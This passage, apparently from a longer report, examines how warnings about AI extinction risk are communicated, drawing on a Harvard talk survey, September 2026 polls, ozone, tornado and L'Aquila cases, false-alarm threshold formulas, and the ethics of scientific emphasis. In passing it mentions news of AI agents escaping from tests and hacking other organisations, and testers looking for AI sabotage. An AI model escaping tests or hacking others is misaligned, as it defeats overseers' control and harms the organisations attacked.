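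The researchers asked the 2023 survey's question about extinction or disempowerment, but told people to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people in the room, 89 answered both times. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which the paper reports as a rise from 50% to 70%. Most people didn't change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 went up and 6 went down. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more because the survey offered only seven ranges, so a few people who crossed a boundary could move it by 20 points.

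Newcomers moved the most:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers. The experts' fall comes from two people, so it is weak evidence that the case for doom stops persuading people once they know the subject well. People who already know an argument also have less reason to change their minds when they hear it again, whether it is good or bad.

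The audience had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with an alarming title, and its median before the talk was ten times the AI researchers' 5% in 2023, though the added assumption may account for some of the gap. Half the people in the room did not complete both surveys, and some who did may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker they had just heard. Kestin and Soares acknowledge these limits. The lack of a control group is just as serious. In the gateway experiment, belief in climate change rose among people who had read about cartoons, so some of the change at Harvard may have come from answering the same question twice. There was also no follow-up survey weeks later.

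The event is fair evidence that an hour of argument can shift the views of some newcomers who are willing to listen. An adviser can't infer from it how a sceptical minister would respond, or whether a calmer talk would have shifted people's views just as much.

### The missing trial

There seems to be no published experiment that randomly gives people a median, a worst case or a full range of experts' estimates of AI risk and compares what they understand. It wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could give each participant one of the four short briefings on the 2023 survey, and then ask what most AI researchers think, how much they disagree, how far the participant trusts them and what the government should do. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d = 0.1$ between two briefings, they would need

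$$n \approx \frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.1^2} \approx 1{,}570$$

people for each, or about 6,300 in all, roughly the size of the American replication of the gateway model. An effect as small as the 27-country study's 0.02 would need 25 times as many.

The researchers would also have to decide what counts as success. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that at least some of the public must demand action on AI. A campaigner who agrees would judge a briefing by how many people it led to demand action. An adviser should judge it by how accurately the minister understood expert opinion afterwards, and so might prefer a different briefing.

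### The polls of September 2026

Americans were polled several times in the weeks after Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger gave their warnings on 8 September. The first results came from an online poll of 2,064 adults for Politico on 13–15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. About half thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they are saying, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

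CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (end of September 2026) found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. As in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, more familiar dangers worried people more. Asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

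It would be easy to present these numbers as the effect of the warnings, but a poll taken after an event can't show what people would have said without it. We need the equivalent of a control group:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{change among people who heard it}) - (\text{change among similar people who didn't}).$$

A single poll can't measure either change. Comparing it with an earlier poll gives the change for everyone, including the effect of whatever else happened in between. In 2026 that meant an election campaign, growing fears about jobs, and news of AI agents escaping from tests and hacking other organisations.

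Americans' opinion of AI was also worsening before September. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported in March that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that the share angry about AI had risen from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. If opinion had kept worsening in September, campaigners could have credited the warnings with a trend that began much earlier.

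In fact, the questions with an earlier reading hardly moved:

| Question | Before the warnings | After the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI do more harm than good in your daily life? (Quinnipiac both times) | 55% more harm, March | 53% more harm, September |
| Is AI advancing too quickly? (Pew, then AP-NORC) | 63% too quickly, February | 64% too quickly, September |

The February figure comes from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and the September figure comes from an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults that Labow (2026) describes in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. The two aren't strictly comparable, because 16% of people in the Pew survey said they weren't sure, whereas nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave an opinion on the pace. Among people with an opinion, the share who said "too quickly" was about 75% in February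 and 66% in September. That apparent fall probably doesn't reflect a real change in opinion, and neither does the apparent rise from 63% to 64% among all respondents.

The warnings may still have had an effect. Two polls with margins of error of 3 points each can't reliably detect a change smaller than about 4 points. The questions were also about daily life and the pace of development, so someone newly afraid of extinction might not have changed their answers. The table does rule out a large, general swing against AI on these two questions, unless something else pushed opinion the other way at the same time.

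The wording of a poll question can affect the answers more than the events before it. In autumn 2025, a year before the warnings, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, found that just under two-thirds of Americans supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. In September 2026, 48% of people in the Politico poll wanted a pause when the alternative was to continue for the sake of AI's benefits. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. Many people who would accept a pause choose something milder when they can, so these figures don't show that support for a pause halved in a year.

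A pollster could test the effect of a warning by showing it to a random half of the sample before asking the questions. This would measure the immediate effect of reading it, but not the effect of a month of headlines.

### What officials do with forecasts

Nearly all of these experiments tested members of the public, who read a message once and couldn't ask questions. Ministers have advisers, deadlines and voters, and may respond differently.

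The most relevant evidence comes from the 2015 Paris climate conference. In *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts* (2017), Valentina Bosetti and colleagues asked roughly 200 policymakers and negotiators there how much they expected the world to warm by 2100, then showed them a summary of climate model forecasts and asked again. The officials gave the forecasts less weight than their own earlier opinions, and changed their estimates less than a group of European business students who started with similar beliefs.

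Bosetti's team also varied the format. Officials moved further towards the forecasts when they saw each model's estimate as well as the range, but this made no difference to the students. This is the best direct evidence for giving a minister the individual answers, or the share of experts at each level, instead of only a median or an interval. But it is one experiment about models that predict a quantity, and nobody knows whether officials would respond the same way to individual experts' guesses about extinction.

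Officials can also misuse a range. *How do policymakers update their beliefs?* (2023), by Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville, reports experiments with policymakers, practitioners and researchers at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops. Participants paid too little attention to the confidence intervals around new results, and changed their minds more for good news than for bad. A minister with the same habits would focus on the 5% estimate, pay too little attention to the 0% to 70% range, and accept a low estimate more readily than a high one.

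Research can still change what officials do. In a trial with Brazilian mayors, Jonas Hjort and colleagues (2021) told some of them about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Those mayors' towns became about ten percentage points more likely to send such letters. But the letters were cheap and uncontroversial, and the evidence came from randomised trials. A minister considering a halt to the largest AI training runs would face an expensive, controversial decision without evidence from such trials. No published experiment appears to have tested how any description of the risk would affect that decision.

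## What a false alarm costs

Even when a warning of an unlikely disaster is sound, the disaster usually won't happen. If a researcher tells a minister that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the minister backs a slowdown, the minister may never learn whether it was needed. Whether people stop listening after such warnings, as the ozone scientist Jonathan Shanklin feared, is partly an empirical question.

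### The Arctic ozone hole of 1992

In the winter of 1991–92, NASA led an expedition to study the ozone layer over the Arctic. Chlorine from CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators, collects high in the atmosphere. In extreme cold, icy clouds form there and convert the chlorine into a form that destroys ozone when sunlight returns at the end of winter. On 20 January, a research plane flying from Maine measured 1.5 parts per billion of chlorine monoxide, the compound that signals this process. The normal summer level at middle latitudes is about 0.02.

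According to NASA's history of the ozone programme (2023), the expedition's leaders could wait two months for complete results, but by then an ozone hole might already have exposed millions of people to ultraviolet light. On an earlier expedition, the scientists had agreed to keep anything they were still arguing about out of press releases, but this time they dropped the rule. At a press conference on 3 February, the project's manager, Michael Kurylo, and its chief scientist, James Anderson, said that a hole over the Northern Hemisphere was "increasingly likely" and that 30% of the ozone could be gone by March. Kurylo said everyone should be alarmed.

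Politicians responded within days. The Senate voted 96–0 in favor of ending CFC production sooner, and on 11 February President George H. W. Bush moved the American deadline from 2000 to the end of 1995. Senator Al Gore spoke of an ozone hole over Kennebunkport, where Bush had a summer home, though NASA had never predicted one there. Time's *The Ozone Vanishes and Not Just Over the South Pole* (1992) told readers that "the threat is here and now". It explained only much further down that no hole would form that year if the winds around the pole broke up before the sun returned.

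No ozone hole formed. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Arctic Measurements Indicate the Chilly Prospect of Ozone Depletion* (1992), the cold broke in the second half of January, before the press conference. The satellite that measured chlorine monoxide could not observe the polar air again until February, and by then levels had dropped. The project's chemists were right about the chlorine, but their forecast failed because of the weather. Meteorologists at NASA and its partner agency NOAA later complained that the chemists, who dominated the project, had ignored their dissent.

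The ozone loss was real but smaller than feared. About 20% of the ozone at altitudes of 16 to 17 kilometres disappeared, and average ozone over the Northern Hemisphere that winter was the lowest in 13 years of satellite records.

### What the warning cost NASA

NASA withdrew the warning on 30 April. The *Washington Times* ran a column headed "NASA Cries Wolf on Ozone", and the *Wall Street Journal* called the reversal another blow to the agency's credibility. Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992) accused NASA of timing the announcement to help its budget request. It also argued that ozone depletion was "less a crisis than a nuisance" and might not be happening globally at all, using a failed forecast about one winter as an argument against a whole field of research. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows replied that the missing hole showed only that more than one thing was going on in the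 atmosphere.

Brysse and colleagues say the episode made NASA more cautious. They quote a spokesman who said the agency would put out no further press release until it had "a complete story to tell". But according to NASA's history, he said this that same spring, when the agency refused to let some of the team publish an interim report based on newer data. So the remark is weak evidence of lasting caution. It points instead to a separate mistake, which was that NASA's scientists knew by early March that the danger had passed, but the agency left its warning in place for almost two more months.

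The false alarm gave NASA's critics a story they could use for years, but it's hard to find a decision that it changed for the worse. In 1995, Republicans in Congress introduced a bill to delay the CFC ban, and it failed. Bush's faster deadline made sense even without an Arctic hole, because satellites had found that ozone over part of the middle latitudes was declining by as much as 8% a decade.

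Anderson told Time in 1992 that if an Arctic ozone hole didn't appear that spring, one would almost certainly appear within a few years. Severe Arctic loss did not occur until spring 2011, more than a decade later than he had predicted, after unusually long-lasting cold. Manney, Santee and colleagues found in *Unprecedented Arctic ozone loss in 2011* that more than 80% of the ozone had gone at altitudes of 18 to 20 kilometres, the first Arctic loss comparable to the Antarctic hole. In 2020 the local loss peaked at 93%, according to *Near-Complete Local Reduction of Arctic Stratospheric Ozone by Severe Chemical Loss*.

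### Seventy-nine forecasts of apocalypse

Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, collected 79 forecasts of climate catastrophe made since the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 had passed without the predicted disaster. A press release about the study, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), reports that the 11 forecasts from before 2000 put the disaster an average of 22 years away, and the 68 later ones an average of 21. Rode and Fischbeck conclude that the predicted apocalypse is always about 20 years away, and that repeated failures can undermine trust in the underlying science.

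How much we can learn from 48 failed forecasts out of 48 depends on the kind of disaster. Rode and Fischbeck point out that people can only observe forecasts of a true apocalypse failing, so they would see a perfect record of failure whether the forecasters were foolish or unlucky.

For disasters that some people would survive, the record does count against the forecasters. If each of the 48 had a 10% chance of coming true and they were independent, the chance that none did would be

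$$0.9^{48} \approx 0.6\%.$$

If each expired forecast had a 1% chance of coming true, there would be a 62% chance that all of them failed. The forecasts weren't independent, though, since Paul Ehrlich and the then Prince Charles each made several. Some also set a deadline for action, as when Prince Charles warned of irretrievable collapse unless people acted in time. Such a deadline can pass without anything visible happening on the day.

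A forecaster could honestly say that a disaster is "about 20 years" away in 1970 and again in 2000. If the disaster has a 5% chance of happening each year, the average wait is 20 years, and after 30 quiet years it is still 20 years. But she should become less sure of the 5% as quiet years pass, because at that rate there is only an 8% chance of going 50 years without the disaster.

About 43% of the forecasts in Rode and Fischbeck's study didn't mention uncertainty, and these tended to turn up more often in online searches. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their forecasts, while other people did so in less than half of theirs. So the public probably heard most from the forecasters who were most certain, and may blame scientists for failed forecasts that mostly came from other people. Rode and Fischbeck counted forecasts and search results, but didn't measure whether the failed forecasts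 made anyone trust scientists less.

### Tornado warnings

The best field evidence on whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings comes from American tornado warnings, because forecasters issue many of them and about three in four are false alarms. If false alarms have this effect, tornadoes should do more harm in places where false alarms are common.

The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter tested this in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* using tornado records that began in 1986. They found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a higher share of warnings were false alarms, even after allowing for the tornadoes' strength and frequency and how much warning people had. They had no data on how people responded to warnings, so they could only infer that people had ignored them.

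Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed people within a month of each event about what they had done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter or otherwise protect themselves, but they didn't think false alarms were any more common than people elsewhere did. If they had stopped responding because they had lost faith in the warnings, we would expect them to have noticed the false alarms, so something else about those counties may explain part of the result.

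A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no link between a county's real false alarm rate and whether people acted on warnings. It drew on four surveys of about 4,160 people in the southeastern United States. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act. Perhaps those who pay close attention to the weather both notice more false alarms and take more precautions.

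Lim and colleagues also describe a study by Joseph Ripberger and others in which both false alarms and tornadoes that struck without a warning lowered trust in the National Weather Service. Forecasters can't avoid both mistakes just by changing how readily they warn. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that when forecasters began to demand stronger evidence before warning, they raised fewer false alarms but missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover.

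Together, these studies suggest that false alarms may reduce people's response somewhat, but they don't support the idea that everyone stops listening. It isn't clear how far this applies to AI. A false tornado warning takes half an hour of a family's time, and they hear another warning soon enough. A government that halted AI development over a danger that never appeared would have given up far more, and might remember it for a generation.

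### The reassurance at L'Aquila

People who worry about false alarms sometimes cause harm by overcorrecting. By early 2009, small earthquakes had been shaking the Italian city of L'Aquila for months, and a laboratory technician was frightening people with predictions based on radon gas. On 31 March, the government's commission on major risks met there to discuss the tremors. Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the civil protection agency, told a television reporter that scientists saw no danger because the tremors were releasing energy, and agreed that people could relax with a glass of wine.

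Six days later, an earthquake killed more than 300 people. Many families in the area customarily spent the night outdoors after a strong tremor, and relatives of some victims said their families had stayed inside because of the official reassurance. In 2012, a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter. An appeal court later cleared the scientists but upheld De Bernardinis's conviction and reduced his sentence.

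A large earthquake was still unlikely that week, and the technician's method had no scientific support. The officials could truthfully have said that the danger was low but higher than usual. "No danger" was simpler and calmed people down, but it left them with no reason to spend a cold night outdoors as a precaution.

### When a warning is worth giving

We can weigh false alarms against false reassurance with the same test as for a pause in AI development. Let $p$ be the probability of the disaster, $L$ the loss that acting would avoid and $C$ the cost of acting. A warning that leads to action is worthwhile when

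$$pL > C.$$

If $C = 1$ and $L = 200$, the threshold is 0.5%. Even if the risk is estimated correctly, warnings issued at that threshold would be false alarms 199 times out of 200.

Now suppose that the person who gives the warning loses credibility worth $K$ if nothing happens. The condition becomes

$$pL > C + (1-p)K, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C+K}{L+K}.$$

With $K = 5$, the threshold is $6/205$, or about 2.9%, which is nearly six times as high. A researcher who wants to be believed next time therefore has good reason to keep quiet about some dangers that would otherwise be worth a warning.

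Whether $K = 5$ is reasonable depends on how much a false alarm reduces the government's willingness to act on later warnings. Suppose there will be one more warning, about a real and equally serious danger, and today's false alarm makes the government 2.5 percentage points less likely to act on it. Then $K = 0.025 \times 200 = 5$. The table shows what happens if the damage to credibility is greater.

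| Drop in the chance of acting on a later, real warning | $K$ | Warn if $p$ is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5% |
| 2.5 points | 5 | 2.9% |
| 10 points | 20 | 9.5% |
| 25 points | 50 | 20.4% |

A researcher who puts the risk at 10% should therefore warn unless one false alarm would lower the chance of action on the next real danger by more than about 10 percentage points. Nobody has measured how much a false alarm about AI would lower the chance that governments act on the next warning. Judging by the tornado studies, a single false alarm seems unlikely to cause a drop that large, though responding to a tornado warning takes much less effort.

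The formula assumes that the minister always acts on the warning. If she acts only one time in ten and the loss of credibility is still 5, the threshold rises from 2.9% to about 20%, because the researcher risks their reputation for a small chance of doing any good. If the government acts and prevents the disaster, critics may still call the warning a false alarm. Counting the full $K$ in that case too raises the threshold only from 2.9% to 3%.

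### Ten per cent warnings about AI

If Hubinger is right that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, there is a 90% chance that it won't have done so by 2036. That outcome wouldn't show that he was wrong, even if people cite it against him, because a forecaster who says 10% is predicting that the disaster probably won't happen.

How much trust should such a forecaster lose? Take Christiano's 4% for an irreversible loss of control within a year. Suppose a minister thinks he is as likely to be right as a sceptic who says 0.1%, and the year passes safely. The chance that Christiano was the one who was right falls from 50% to

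$$\frac{0.96}{0.96 + 0.999} \approx 49\%.$$

If he had said 90%, the chance that he was right would fall to about 9%. Most of the damage to a forecaster's credibility therefore comes from overconfidence. But repeated modest warnings also damage it. If he said 4% each year for ten safe years, the chance that he was right would be about 40%.

An ideal reasoner would respond this way, but newspapers may be less forgiving. NASA's scientists said "increasingly likely" and "possible", and the *Washington Times* still treated the hole's failure to appear as proof of bad faith. A researcher can't prevent this, but she can state her number, her deadline and her conditions in the same sentence, so that anyone can later check exactly what she claimed.

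Credibility also matters less when the danger is extinction, because a researcher who keeps quiet to protect her reputation benefits from it only if humanity survives. She may still need that reputation to warn of a different danger, or of the same danger with better evidence. She therefore has reason to be careful with weak claims about present AI systems, since people can check those and will judge her larger claims by them. Rode and Fischbeck similarly advise climate scientists to earn trust with small, short-range predictions first.

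### GPT-2 and the pause letter

Critics of AI warnings often cite the language model GPT-2. In February 2019, OpenAI announced that it would release only a small version, because it feared people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and abuse. Headlines described the model as too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

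By later standards GPT-2 was a weak model, and its release did no obvious harm. But OpenAI had called its decision to delay the full release an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It hadn't predicted a disaster. The precaution was also minor, since it delayed one model by nine months, and under the rule above even a small probability of harm justifies a minor precaution. The kinds of misuse OpenAI described did become common once better models were available. The fairest criticism is that the company gave no probability and no test for when the rest would be safe to release, which left room for journalists to present the danger as more certain than OpenAI had.

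In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It argued that developers were moving faster than anyone could make their systems safe, a claim people can still debate. Developers carried on, and no catastrophe followed. Some people now count the letter as another false alarm, even though it didn't predict a disaster within six months.

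### Moving the date of *AI 2027*

A dated scenario is easier to check. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, described month by month how AI might automate its own development and become superintelligent during 2027, with two endings, one more hopeful than the other. Many readers took the title as a prediction that this would happen in 2027. In November 2025, the authors added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

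Those statements are compatible. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other single year, and spreads the rest over the following decades. Her most likely year is 2027, but she thinks there is an 80% chance that the event will happen later. Putting 2027 in the title attracts readers, but it also means the forecast will probably look like a false alarm.

The dates then moved in both directions. In January 2026, the forecasters responded to news articles about later revisions by publishing a correction of common misunderstandings. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the rapid final stage would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's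 median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) returned to the original year in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculated that the world was five months ahead of the scenario, based on the part of METR's estimated speed-up at Anthropic that was due to AI. They all now think an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest in the group, still gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

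Critics can fairly say that a forecast that moves this far in three months isn't very reliable. It rests heavily on one estimate for one company, and METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Changing a date isn't a fault in itself, but a date that always moves the same way is a warning sign, because a forecaster who expects her next revision to be later should already have chosen a later date. The climate forecasts that Rode and Fischbeck collected, taken as a group, moved later by about a year every year. The *AI 2027* group moved its dates later and then earlier as new measurements came in.

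The November forecast is also bolder than the original. In 2025, the authors never said that such a system was more likely than not to arrive by the end of 2027, so they would not have been wrong if it hadn't. Now, if 2028 begins without one and nobody has slowed development, they will have been wrong about something they called likely.

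## Honesty and the choice of emphasis

A researcher who keeps quiet about a danger to protect her credibility is choosing what to say for its effect on the audience, as is a forecaster who puts an early date in a title to attract readers. In climate science, arguments about whether this is honest usually start with a remark the Stanford climatologist Stephen Schneider made to *Discover* magazine in 1989.

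### Schneider's double ethical bind

Schneider said that scientists promise to tell the whole truth, including every doubt and caveat. But they also want to prevent a disaster, and for that they need public support and plenty of publicity. So, he said, they "have to offer up scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements" and say little about any doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. He said each scientist had to decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest, and added, "I hope that means being both."

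Critics soon quoted the remark without its ending. According to the Swedish climate blog Uppsalainitiativet (2014), the *Detroit News* misrepresented it almost immediately, and Schneider answered that he had never believed the ends justify the means. Quiggin (2004), in *Misquotable quotes*, marks the sentences missing from a version on the website of John Daly, who rejected mainstream climate science. In March 1996, the economist Julian Simon quoted Schneider in the American Physical Society's newsletter as saying "Scientists should consider stretching the truth". Schneider had never said this, and Simon admitted the error only after the issue was in print.

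In his reply, Schneider (1996) explained that he had been complaining about the media, where nobody gets enough time to describe all the caveats or all the plausible threats. Times Higher Education's *No grey areas in a green's world* adds that he meant the lines about scary scenarios as a tongue-in-cheek caricature. His critics clearly treated him unfairly. Still, the full remark deserves some criticism, because talk of a "balance" between honesty and effectiveness suggests that a scientist might give up a little of one for the other.

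His advice on escaping the bind is more useful than the remark itself. He recommended metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and a range of publications, from short articles to books, for people who want the caveats. He urged scientists to say which of their probabilities are subjective and what they rest on, and to explain that what can happen and how likely it is are scientific questions, while what to do about it is a value choice. Neel Nanda mixed the two when he put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". The second part is a value judgment, because a minister could accept his number and still disagree about how much risk is too much.

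### Understating for effect

Jonathan Shanklin described the opposite choice of emphasis when he remarked that scientists' best guesses were often worse than those in the IPCC's report. Brysse and colleagues take him to mean that scientists published milder conclusions than they believed, to protect their own reputations or the assessment's. They ask what good credibility is if scientists don't use it to warn people about real hazards.

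When Shanklin warned against crying wolf, he added that in the end "the sky does fall in". Brysse and colleagues point out that this mixes two stories. The boy who cried wolf lost his credibility, so nobody came when a wolf appeared. Chicken Little thought the sky was falling, and the animals who believed her panicked and ran into the fox's den. A researcher who always says less than she believes avoids Chicken Little's mistake, but she fails to raise the alarm when the danger is real.

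Most people would condemn a scientist who expected the sea to rise by half a metre but announced a metre. Understating the rise by the same amount misleads the public just as much. An IPCC author has a partial excuse, because the report gives conclusions that a group can support, and a reader who knows this won't mistake them for any one author's opinion. She has no such excuse if she presents the group's figure as her own best guess.

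### How much evidence is enough

It might seem that scientists could escape the bind by reporting only what the evidence establishes. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this is impossible, because values help to decide when the evidence has established something. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work.
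2. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. Scientists therefore make ethical judgments as part of their work.

Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal amount of poison with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. We want to be much surer that the drug is safe. He also wondered how confident the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question that way.

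We can write the fourth premise as a formula. Let $p$ be the probability that a claim is true, $A$ the harm of wrongly accepting it and $R$ the harm of wrongly rejecting it. Accepting it has the lower expected harm when

$$(1-p)A < pR, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \frac{A}{A+R}.$$

If wrongly passing the drug is 999 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, we need to be 99.9% sure that it is safe. If wrongly passing the buckles is four times as bad as wrongly rejecting them, 80% is enough.

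The philosopher Carl Hempel introduced the term "inductive risk" for the risk of being wrong when we accept or reject a claim. Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that scientists take this risk long before they announce a conclusion. Her examples come from experiments on whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer in laboratory animals. Researchers must decide how large a difference between exposed and unexposed animals counts as a real effect. A strict standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more real dangers, and a lax one does the reverse. Only a better experiment, such as one with more animals, can reduce both errors. People who test AI models face the same choice when they decide how much suspicious behaviour to count as evidence of sabotage, and a minister who reads the final report will probably never learn that they made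 it.

Douglas agrees with Hempel that a value judgment is never evidence for or against a hypothesis, so scientists may not believe something just because it would be useful. On her view, a researcher may warn about extinction on weaker evidence than she would need to warn about a minor fault, because silence could do so much harm. But a researcher who thinks the probability of extinction is 5% should not say it is 20% to get more attention.

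### Probabilities instead of verdicts

In the earlier example, a pause in AI development means a loss of 6 units and prevents a possible loss of 100. If a minister wrongly accepts that a catastrophe is coming, she loses 6 units on a needless pause. If she wrongly rejects it, she loses 94 more than she would have lost by pausing. The formula therefore puts the threshold for accepting it at $6/(6+94)$, or 6%. At a probability of 7% she should pause, but it would be absurd for a scientist to announce that a catastrophe is coming.

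Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, saw the problem as a confusion between accepting a claim and acting on it. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. A doctor who wants to vaccinate a child needs to be surer of this than a vet who wants to vaccinate a pet monkey. If a scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, she can't serve both. Jeffrey thought she should tell them the probability and let each decide.

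Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, so she has again decided that her evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists have no business accepting hypotheses about probabilities either. He admitted serious difficulties with his view, including that nobody had a satisfactory theory of how to derive a probability from evidence. He also noted that physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probabilities.

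Jeffrey is right that a person can be 5% confident of something without first accepting a statement about her confidence. But a researcher who briefs a minister has to put her confidence into words. Suppose it is vague, somewhere between 4% and 8%, and the minister will pause AI development if the figure is above 6%. Her choice between reporting 5% and 7% then decides the policy. Katie Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion along these lines. She argues that science advisers can't avoid value judgments, partly because they must put their results into a particular form and a public statement differs from a private belief.

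Reporting a range would help here, since "4% to 8%" leaves the minister to decide. The philosopher Gregor Betz has proposed this kind of hedging as a general solution. Scientists can give ranges, state their assumptions, or say only that something is possible, until the hedged claim is beyond reasonable doubt. They then no longer need value judgments to decide whether to assert the claim. Betz thinks the IPCC's rules on uncertainty show how this works in practice.

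His critics reply that a claim hedged until it is certain may be useless. The only range sure to include every answer to the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 0% to 100%, which would give a minister no new information. Deciding how far to hedge also takes judgment, because a narrow range is more helpful but more likely to be wrong. Hedging is still worth doing because it reduces the influence of the researcher's values, even if it can't remove that influence.

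*Making Uncertainties Explicit*, a later discussion of Jeffrey's ideal, sensibly concludes that scientists can achieve it when their choice of method adds little uncertainty of its own and when people are unlikely to misunderstand or manipulate the result. Forecasts of extinction meet neither condition. Froolow's estimate changed sixfold depending on the rule used to combine answers, and many listeners mistake an expert's guess for a measurement. A researcher can still follow Jeffrey by giving a probability, but she needs to explain how she got it.

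### Standards that stay the same

Scientists who adjust their standards of evidence to suit their own values create a problem for people with different values. Stephen John calls this "epistemic risk misalignment" in *Epistemic risk paternalism* (2019). In an earlier paper, *Inductive risk and the contexts of communication*, he used research on neonicotinoids, a class of insecticide suspected of harming bees, to claim that the argument from inductive risk does not apply when scientists address the public.

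A scientist advising one beekeeper about an insecticide can ask how sure he wants to be that it is harmful before he moves his hives. A public statement also reaches farmers, who lose money if the insecticide is banned unnecessarily. If the scientist calls it harmful at 30% confidence because she cares about bees, the farmers can't rely on her. If everyone knows that scientists say "harmful" only when the evidence meets a high, fixed standard, people with opposing interests can rely on the same statement. This argument is close to Ajeya Cotra's case for strict rules of evidence in AI.

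The drawback of a high standard is that scientists will often say nothing about dangers that are real but uncertain, and the public may take their silence for reassurance. John's argument therefore works best for official assessments, provided they state plainly how high the standard is and which dangers did not meet it. It is less convincing as a rule for individual researchers, who can label their opinions as their own.

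Climate scientists seem to feel much the same tension that Schneider described. In interviews for *Value-Free yet Policy-Relevant?*, IPCC authors said they tried to keep moral and political values out of their advice and public statements. But they also felt morally responsible as scientists and wanted their work to be useful to policymakers.

### Saying what you believe

Nate Soares thinks AI researchers trade away honesty for influence they don't get. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute before his book came out in 2025, he urges people to say what they actually believe about the dangers, "loudly and often", even if they work in policy. He recalls a dinner at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest thing they said was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear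 material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity was a bigger worry, and that this could start within three years.

Soares also discusses SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed. One of the drafters concluded that a slightly milder bill might have survived. Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken it for ordinary industry regulation, because they wouldn't expect people who feared extinction to ask for annual reports. He accepts that the bill's failure fits both explanations.

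His main evidence is the response to his book. Of about seven national security professionals he and Yudkowsky approached, five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified statement. But few of the celebrities they cold-emailed replied, and most elected officials declined to comment, though some praised the book in private. This shows that some influential people will listen to a blunt warning, but not that bluntness changes laws. The drafter of SB 1047 also pointed out that what worked in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

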